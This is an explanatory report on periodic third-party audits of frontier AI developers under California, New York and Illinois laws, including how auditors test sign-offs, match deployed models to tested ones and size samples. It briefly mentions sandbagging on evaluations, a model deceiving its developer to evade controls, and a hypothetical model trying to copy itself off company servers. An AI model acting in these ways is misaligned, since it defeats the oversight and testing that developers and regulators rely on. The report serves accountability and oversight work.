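# Periodic third-party audits as a means of enforcing obligations on AI developers

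## What an audit of an AI developer is

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an examination by a body other than the developer or its regulator to establish whether the developer met the requirements that apply to it. The developers concerned are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to write down how they will keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe, and to follow those plans. A periodic audit, repeated every year or at another set interval, is one way to check whether they do.

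A developer knows whether it followed its own safety rules, but outsiders mostly do not, because the evidence sits in internal test results, release checklists, meeting notes and server logs. Suppose a company has promised that it will release no model until its safety officer has reviewed tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot tell from a release whether the review took place. Publishing all the evidence would not easily solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how audits of these companies should work, points out that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take expert judgment to interpret. It proposes letting a few trusted outsiders see the confidential material and report what they conclude.

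### What the law already demands

California acted first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its heaviest duties on any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful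 human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits these risks. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models used only inside the company. The company must describe its approach to each subject but can choose that approach itself. One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and a company that seldom uses them can apparently satisfy the clause by saying so.

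The other duties concern reporting. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report "critical safety incidents". It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. To protect trade secrets or security, it may redact what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years.

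New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, often word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The differences below come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the law firm DLA Piper's comparison of the state laws, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

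| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" each subject | "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
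| Summaries of internal-use risk | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | yes | no |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
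| Independent audit | none | none |

New York's legislature first passed a version of its AI safety bill with an audit requirement, but negotiators dropped the requirement after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). In California, tech industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

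Both laws make it a violation for a large frontier developer to break its own framework, which turns the company's promise into a legal duty. But only the state attorney general can sue over a breach, and the attorney general first has to learn of it. That information can come from the company's own reports or from its employees, so it depends on someone inside the company choosing to disclose the breach. California forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

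Incident reports depend on it too, and their scope is limited. Most kinds of critical safety incident count only if somebody was hurt or the harm stems from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A hack that injures nobody can easily fall outside these terms. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that this happened with a hack involving OpenAI.

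Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require third-party audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

### Audit, evaluation, inspection, licence

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of scrutiny. The promise about the safety officer's review helps to keep them apart.

In a self-assessment, the company checks its own records and announces that it has done so. The transparency reports under SB 53 are an example. Some companies have internal audit departments that have some freedom from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count these as independent, which seems right because the same management employs both the auditors and the product teams.

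An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators might spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But evaluators could find a model harmless without learning whether the safety officer had looked at anything, and an auditor who checks only the paperwork could find every signature in place for a dangerous model.

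In an audit, an outsider asks for the record of the review, compares its date with the release date, and talks to the safety officer and perhaps to the engineers who ran the tests. The auditor is studying the company, though the work may include running or repeating evaluations. Brundage and colleagues define an audit roughly as a methodical examination, by someone qualified, of evidence about an organization's practices, records, technology and statements about itself. The purpose is to let others rely on the organization's statements, its compliance with applicable standards, or both.

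A government inspection can involve the same steps as an audit, but state officials carry it out under legal powers rather than a contract with the company. An investigation starts from a particular event or suspicion. In 2026 California's attorney general opened one into OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A periodic audit happens on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects anything. This is its main appeal as a means of enforcement, because an investigator has no reason to look into a skipped review that has not yet led to harm.

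A licence is permission that a company must hold before it acts. Under a licensing system, the state could block the model's release until it had seen proof of the review. New York's requirement amounts to registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. An audit involves no permission. It mostly examines what the company has already done, and an auditor who finds a violation cannot stop a release.

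### One audit from start to finish

An audit involves four parties. The developer, or auditee, holds the evidence. The auditor sees some of that evidence and forms a judgment. The regulator has the power to act on the judgment but usually sees much less of the evidence. The public sees the least, and includes customers, investors and insurers as well as the people who would suffer in a catastrophe.

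No state has yet received a compulsory audit of an AI developer, so any account of the audit cycle is partly a plan. This account mainly follows the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend, which borrows heavily from financial auditing. As of December 2025, they judged that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI, though they counted a few early cases at the most basic level. In one of these, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

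The cycle begins when the developer and auditor sign a contract that fixes the scope of the audit, the criteria for judging the company, and what the auditor may see. If the scope covers only the company's best-known product, the auditor may never learn of a model that the staff use internally.

Fieldwork comes next and takes up most of the time. The auditor collects documents, interviews staff, examines systems and draws samples. In the running example, the auditor might list the year's releases, pick several, and ask for the review record behind each. If one release has no record, the auditor may have to widen the scope to include the others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to follow such leads and choose their own methods, though a company might prefer them to confirm its methods.

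The auditor then shows the company a draft. The company can correct factual mistakes, supply evidence that the auditor missed, and respond to the preliminary conclusions. This is fair, since auditors make mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to pressure them. The proposed safeguard is to record the company's objections and how the auditor handled them, and to send unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. Companies may also fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety but less clearly good for enforcement, because the regulator may never learn of the violation unless the report mentions the original fault.

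The final report gives the audit's scope and any exclusions, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, recommendations, and how much confidence the conclusions warrant. Under the proposal, the board and top executives get the full report, and in some cases the regulator does too. The public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

Once the regulator has the report, officials can file it, question the company, or open an investigation, and the attorney general can go to court. The auditor cannot punish anyone. The next audit begins some months later and should start by checking whether the company carried out the previous recommendations.

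### Whose rules the auditor applies

An auditor needs criteria, which can come from the developer's own framework or from an external standard written by a legislature, a regulator or a standards body. An audit against the framework checks whether the company did what it said it would. An external standard lets the auditor say that the company's plan is itself too weak.

An audit that measures a developer against its own framework enforces the developer's promises, however weak they are. For example, one developer might promise a safety officer's review, two rounds of outside testing and a month's delay before each release, then miss one of the delays in a busy year. Another might promise only to "consider" testing where appropriate, and do so. The first violates its framework and the second doesn't, although the first is almost certainly more careful. If violations bring penalties, lawyers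 also have a reason to weaken the promises. The state laws limit this a little. They require a framework to address all ten subjects, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company that weakens its commitments openly, with reasons, complies with both rules.

A related worry is that commitments may be too vague to audit. NYU Stern quotes a framework in which the developer says it "may also solicit external expert input." The developer complies with that sentence whether or not it consults an expert, and NYU Stern observes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

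The main reason not to use an external standard from the start is that no good one exists yet. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, concede that frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria. They also warn that if the criteria were badly written, companies would work to meet the letter of them instead of working toward safety, and that a standard that takes years to revise would fall behind a technology that changes within months. NYU Stern considers the limited scope of an audit against the company's own framework an advantage for now, because an auditor can establish whether a review took place without first deciding how safe is safe enough. It still wants other states to go on to set substantive standards for the frameworks. That order seems sensible, as long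 as nobody mistakes a clean result from an audit against the company's own framework for a finding that the company's safeguards are adequate.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields state how much confidence their conclusion deserves, generally using two grades. For limited assurance, auditors do less work, mostly asking questions and reading documents, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest that the company broke its rules. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to conclude that the company complied in all important respects. For the safety officer's reviews, limited assurance might mean reading the written procedure, asking the officer if it was followed, and looking over a list of dates. Reasonable assurance would require checking the underlying records for a good sample of releases, comparing them with system logs that the officer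 does not control, and interviewing the engineers separately.

The higher grade costs more and is more intrusive, so the choice between the two should depend partly on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. Brundage and colleagues adapt the two grades into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The two levels above reasonable assurance are not yet feasible.

Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has agreed to do much less, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap". The gap persisted after scandals such as Enron and Wirecard, and after the reforms that followed Enron. An auditor who samples ten releases out of forty can miss the one that went out without its review. An auditor who relies on the company's documents is more likely to catch honest mistakes than forged records. Brundage and colleagues say that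 audits at their two lower levels are less likely to detect deliberate deception than error.

Auditing an AI developer is also difficult because the systems under audit keep changing. A company can retrain a model, loosen a filter or give the model a new tool within days of the auditor leaving, and a conclusion that was right at the time can then mislead. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version and its safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

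## The Illinois audit requirement, clause by clause

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly repeats duties that California and New York already impose. The new part is subsection 10(d), which requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Several of its terms are loose enough that the first audits could vary considerably in value.

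### Who needs an audit, and from when

The act keeps California's two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue from any line of business in the preceding calendar year. These spare small AI companies, but they leave it unclear whether the act covers a large company that adapts somebody else's model, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts toward the 10^26 total. For example, a bank with billions in revenue might download a very large model and fine-tune it. The bank could fairly argue that it never trained a frontier model, but the act doesn't directly settle the question. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, at one point included a rule on modified models, then deleted it through the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 21 May, the day the Senate voted.

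The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins that April.

The act requires a developer to retain an auditor annually and to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer could sign a contract in December 2028 and receive the report the following autumn. The penalty clause helps somewhat, since it punishes a developer that fails to have an audit performed, and hiring an auditor would not be enough to comply. A court would probably expect a finished audit for each year, but it would still have to decide what counts as a year and how late is too late. The act also doesn't specify which months an audit must examine, so two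 successive audits could leave some months between them unexamined.

### What "this Section" covers

The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10. Although the section is headed "Frontier AI framework", it also includes the transparency reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false or misleading statements. It does not include the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Section 15) or the whistleblower protections (Section 20).

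Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and a Cooley client alert also describe an audit against the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only "framework requirements", which is too narrow if it leaves out the transparency reports. DLA Piper describes an audit of the section on frameworks, which matches the act's text.

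The wording supports that reading. Subsection 10(d) uses "this Section" for what the auditor checks but "this Act" for the published materials that the auditor may see unredacted, so the drafters evidently distinguished between the two. One clause in Section 17 suggests the opposite, though it may be a drafting slip. The section allows federal rules to stand in for the act only if they require audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to those that the act requires, which makes sense only if the act requires such audits.

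The practical difference could be small. A framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer has to follow it. If the developer promises in its framework to report incidents promptly to the authorities, a missed report breaches Section 10 and the auditor can pursue it. If the developer makes no such promise, the auditor probably cannot pursue a missed report. So the developer partly determines the scope of its own audit when it writes the framework.

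### What record the first audit can examine

Illinois's framework and audit requirements both take effect on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that week would have no history of compliance with the framework requirement to review.

Other parts of Section 10 have no separate start date, so they apply from 1 January 2027 with the rest of the act. The first auditor can therefore test a year of transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements. But a transparency report must summarize assessments made under the company's framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until a year after the reporting requirement takes effect.

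The large developers will have frameworks anyway, because California has required them since January 2026. But if a company skipped a safety officer's review in 2027, the breach would fall under California's law or New York's, and the company could argue that an Illinois auditor has no need to see the record. That argument would be weaker if the company had publicly claimed in 2027 that it was following its framework, because the ban on misleading statements would already have applied to that claim, and an auditor could hardly check it without the records.

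One advantage of the missing completion date is that an auditor who does the fieldwork late in 2028 will have most of a year under the framework to examine.

### Competence, independence and access

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such experts as contractors would seem to qualify, and the act does not expressly require the firm to put them on the audit. Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors, so nobody checks their qualifications in advance. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the act does not define.

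The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, so the auditor cannot own shares in the developer. The developer also may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. "Materials" plainly covers the record of a safety officer's review, but less clearly covers an interview with the officer or a chance to test the model.

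In return, the developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act's examples include limits on taking notes, copying and keeping documents, and a requirement to read them on the premises. Such limits are reasonable for a document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards against weapons advice, but they could seriously hamper an audit if applied to ordinary records. The lead auditor has to certify the results, and would struggle to defend them a year later without notes. If a developer restricted access too much, the auditor could presumably report that as a deviation, because Section 10 requires the developer to grant access.

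### The report and its readers

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations, give the rationale for them, and recommend improvements to the developer's procedures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement its obligations and given them enough authority. Finally, it must list who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, the methods used, and the kinds of information reviewed, and it must include the lead auditor's signature.

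The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so the auditor must interpret them. If a company skipped one review in forty, one auditor might omit it as a minor lapse, while another might report it because the skipped review concerned the company's most dangerous model. The assessment of internal controls has no such threshold. It may be the more useful part of the report, because the auditor has to examine how the company prevents skipped reviews even if none were skipped that year. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by appointing a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, giving the board or a committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and documenting how staff should escalate incidents.

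The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a short summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

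Officials can request access to the report, but their version may have the same redactions as the public one. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. But a separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests. The legislature apparently expected officials to get one sometimes, perhaps because a developer volunteers it or the attorney general demands it in an investigation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

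Developers have reason to redact heavily. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's written policies and its actual practice. An official who suspected excessive redaction would have trouble proving it without the unredacted report. The act also requires officials to review developers' incident reports, but not their audit reports.

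### Audit clauses that failed in California and New York

California's legislature passed an audit requirement two years before Illinois did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to assess their models' risks and adopt safeguards "subject to third-party auditing", according to a later bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill amid industry opposition. The veto is weak evidence about the politics of audits in particular, because the bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

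Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, and Wiener drew on their report for his next bill, SB 53. Early versions of SB 53 again required audits, but an amendment had removed the requirement by 5 September 2025, when Transformer published *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. That was six days before the hearing for which the same Assembly committee prepared its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Industry pressure is the most likely reason for the removal, given the lobbying that Winshell reported and the "11th-hour amendments" that weakened the bill.

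The bill that New York's legislature approved in 2025 included third-party audits among its duties, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The state's procedure made it easy for negotiators to drop the audits later. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the governor can demand changes to a bill after it passes, then sign the original on the understanding that legislative leaders will introduce a second bill with the changes. Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with roughly one bill in seven. In this case the second bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article that the legislature had passed, so a clause could disappear without anyone proposing its deletion. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a separate bill on third-party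 verification in May 2026, which Smith Moses (2026) lists as still in committee.

### How Illinois rewrote the clause

Edly-Allen had proposed audits in February 2026 in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), a broader bill that also covered chatbots. The version that became law passed both chambers within 16 days of its first amendment. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed that amendment on 11 May 2026, to a bill that had sat in the Senate since January 2025. The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May.

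The audit clause changed a great deal in those sixteen days. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor. Curran was right, because the first text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, required only that the audit be "consistent with best practices". The state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, all requested or recommended changes. Edly-Allen filed the second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May, and its audit wording became law.

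| | First text, 11 May 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | no rule | "demonstrated competence", with experience of hiring safety experts |
| Financial ties | no rule | no financial interest in each other; no pay that depends on the results |
| Security limits on the auditor | none mentioned | developer may restrict notes, copies and removal of documents |
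| Breaches in the report | any that the auditor identifies | material deviations |
| Deadline for publication | none | 30 days after receipt |
| Redactions in the copy that officials request | only those that federal law requires | all those permitted in the public copy |
| Federal substitute must include audits | no | yes |

The revision made the auditor more credible but lets the state see less of what the auditor finds. Under the first version, officials could have read nearly the whole report on request, including small breaches. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

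### The case for and against

In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker, on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, to veto the bill or at least strike subsection 10(d). Bos argued that companies would be penalized for failing to do something impossible, because the act requires audits under generally accepted standards, but nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models and no organization certifies auditors for this work. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), another trade association, also raised the shortage of auditors and wanted Illinois to wait for results from the California and New York laws.

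CCIA, another trade association, suggested in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that Illinois instead study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Virginia has told a state department to investigate whether objective metrics for AI risk exist, and whether the state could license and supervise private organizations that verify AI systems.

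NYU Stern answered that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare and that the mandate will create demand for expertise and methods. It added that the audit tests a company only against its own framework. This last point is the strongest reply, because much of Bos's letter treats the audit as a judgment on whether a model is safe.

The opponents have a stronger case about the auditors. The act assigns nobody to judge auditors' competence, so a developer that hires a weak auditor in good faith cannot know whether the attorney general will accept the result. NYU Stern supports the law but suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

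Schweikert also recorded some weaker objections. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million threshold excludes nearly all of these startups, though Kudon also argued that AI companies will reach it more easily as the industry grows. He was right that the audit clause departs from the template the industry had hoped three states would share.

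OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to help build a national standard for the most capable models. Their support is some evidence that developers can comply with the audit requirement, although Bos also observed that large incumbents can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told legislators that three of the leading companies had found, in their own evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the safeguards. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed the bill but worried that such modest requirements could become "locked in as the long-term norm".

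### Federal substitutes and the dispute over pre-emption

Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the act by following a federal rule instead. The state agency designates which federal laws, regulations or guidance documents qualify. To qualify, a rule must require incident reporting at least as strict as the state's and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. It must also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. California and New York have similar provisions, but only Illinois added the condition about audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

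A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the agency. From then on, failing to meet the federal standard also violates the Illinois act. This could give a federal document more force than it has under federal law. If the agency designated voluntary guidance and a developer declared that it would rely on that guidance, Illinois's attorney general could sue over a breach. The developer can revoke its declaration, and the ordinary state duties then apply again.

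In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks that federal requirements could qualify under Section 17 if the administration added audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to qualifying. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers.

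Illinois chose to make the concession in Section 17. Pre-emption would take that choice away, because Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It has twice declined to do this for AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill after a compromise collapsed (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in December despite intense pressure from the White House (PYMNTS, *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill*, 2025).

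Trump also issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI, and Levi and colleagues write that Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and no federal statute displaced the Illinois act when Pritzker signed it. Pritzker said at the time that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, and blamed "special interests" for their failure to do so (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Section 35 of the act pre-empts Illinois's own cities by making the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

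## How auditors test whether a developer complied

To check a promise, an auditor has to make it specific enough that a record could show it was broken. A promise to release no model until the safety officer has reviewed its biological-weapons tests leaves much open to argument, even though it sounds specific.

### From a promise to a criterion

"Release" could mean only a public launch, or also a preview for a few business customers or use by the company's own staff. "Model" could mean each named product or each version, including small, unannounced updates. An officer who opened the results file for a minute before signing has arguably "reviewed" it. If the framework defines these words, the auditor uses its definitions. Otherwise the auditor and the company have to agree on definitions before fieldwork. The auditor should print the definitions in the report, because a narrow definition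 of "release" can determine the result before any testing is done.

The auditor now has a criterion, a statement that the evidence can show to be true or false. Here the criterion might cover every model version that anyone outside the company could use during 2028. For each version, the safety officer must have recorded an approval before the first outside use, after seeing complete results of the framework's biological tests on that version. A release would fail if the approval was missing or late, if some tests were unfinished, or if the company tested a different version.

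The auditor also has to determine which of the developer's documents applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. An auditor working under a state law would presumably apply the document that the company adopted to satisfy that law. A breach of the stronger policy would then matter only if the company had misled people about following it.

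An auditor has to judge each release by the version of the developer's framework in force on the day of the release, because frameworks change during the year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

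### Testing the sign-off

Auditors call a procedure like the safety officer's sign-off a control. They test separately whether the control would prevent a breach if everyone followed it (its design) and whether people did follow it all year (its operation). To test the design, an auditor typically reads the written procedure and then traces one release from start to finish with the people who handled it. If an engineer can publish a model without waiting for the signature, the design is weak even if nobody has done so.

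For the operation of the control, the auditor needs evidence on each part of the criterion.

| What the auditor must establish | Where to look | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| The list of releases is complete | server logs, billing records, customer contracts | a version that customers used but the list omits |
| The tests were complete | raw test outputs, time stamps, repeat runs of some tests | missing tasks, or scores that the auditor cannot come close to |
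| The approval came before the release | dated decision record, interviews with the officer and engineers | a signature later than the first outside use |
| The company tested the model it released | file fingerprints, configuration records, comparison of outputs | a tested version that differs from the released one |

A time stamp from a system that the safety officer cannot edit is more reliable than a date the officer typed, and both are more reliable than the officer's memory. Interviews are still useful, because records seldom show how seriously anyone took the review. The auditor can ask the officer what result would have led them to refuse a release, and whether they have ever refused one. An officer who approved all forty releases and cannot name such a result probably signed off without seriously reviewing them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several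 departments to learn how people make decisions in practice and what incentives the people who wrote the documents had.

An auditor can repeat some of the company's dangerous-capability tests to check whether it ran them as described. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so the auditor should decide before the repeat run how large a difference to accept. A successful repeat doesn't show that the test was sound. For example, a model that recognizes the test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, in both the company's run and the auditor's. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

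Controls that run as software are easier to test than controls that depend on people. Suppose the company's release system blocks publication of a model until the officer has approved it. The auditor can try to publish an unapproved dummy model in a test environment. A single blocked attempt is good evidence that the control works, because the software will behave the same way until somebody changes it. The auditor then needs the history of changes to that code, the names of everyone who can override it, and a log of the overrides. If the officer instead approves releases by email, the auditor has to go through the emails.

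A control can also work well in one place and be missing in another. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed such a gap in August. Its bioweapon classifiers, filters meant to catch requests for help with such weapons, had been off for about eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict as a result. An auditor who tested the filters only where they were switched on would have missed the gap. To find it, the auditor would have needed a list of every way people reach the model, which is partly a question of the audit's scope.

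### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Auditors can't rely on any of this evidence if the company tested one model and released another. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers often keep training a model after the first safety tests, and the released version may be a few weeks newer than the one the testers saw.

The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If the model file that the testers used and the file on the company's servers have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. But the auditor has to calculate the second hash on the live servers, or watch someone do it, to avoid relying on the company's word. Hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different hash even though the model behaves much the same.

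The other approach is to compare behaviour. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the second of their four assurance levels to develop statistical signatures of models. An auditor might send the same few thousand prompts to the tested copy and to the public service, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This doesn't require access to the servers, but it could easily miss a small difference that matters only for rare, dangerous requests.

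Copies of a model with identical files can behave differently under different settings, so the auditor also compares the standing instructions given to the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can operate. This comparison shows a match only on the day it is made, and confirming that the match persists takes continuous monitoring.

### How many records to check

A company that releases forty versions in a year has only forty sign-offs, so an auditor should check them all. A random sample of ten would miss a single skipped review three times out of four.

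Other promises produce far more records. Suppose the company promises in its framework that staff will investigate every internal monitoring alert within a day, and there were 10,000 alerts last year. If staff failed to do this for a share *d* of the alerts, each randomly drawn alert has a probability of 1 − *d* of being compliant, so a random sample of *n* alerts has a probability of about (1 − *d*)^*n* of containing no breaches.

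If 5% of alerts broke the rule, an auditor would have to check at least 59 for the probability of finding no breach to fall below 5% (0.95^59 is about 0.049). So an auditor who checks 59 alerts and finds no breach can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the alerts broke the rule. To say the same about 1%, the auditor needs 299 alerts with no breach. As a rule of thumb, showing that the breach rate is below *d* takes a sample of about 3/*d*, so lowering *d* to a tenth of its value means checking about ten times as many records.

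"95% confidence" here means that if the true breach rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would contain no breaches less than one time in twenty. A clean sample does not show that there were few breaches overall. A company that was late with 400 of its 10,000 alerts would still get a clean result about one time in eleven.

If one of the 59 sampled alerts was late, the auditor can conclude only that the rate of late alerts is below about 8%. The auditor must plan for a sample of 93 to be able to find one late alert and still conclude that the rate is below 5%.

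Sampling estimates how often a company breaks a rule, but that rate may hardly matter for catastrophic risk. Suppose staff handled 9,999 alerts on time but for a week ignored one about a model trying to copy itself off the company's servers. A sample of 299 alerts would miss that one 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to check 9,500 alerts, so sampling would save little work.

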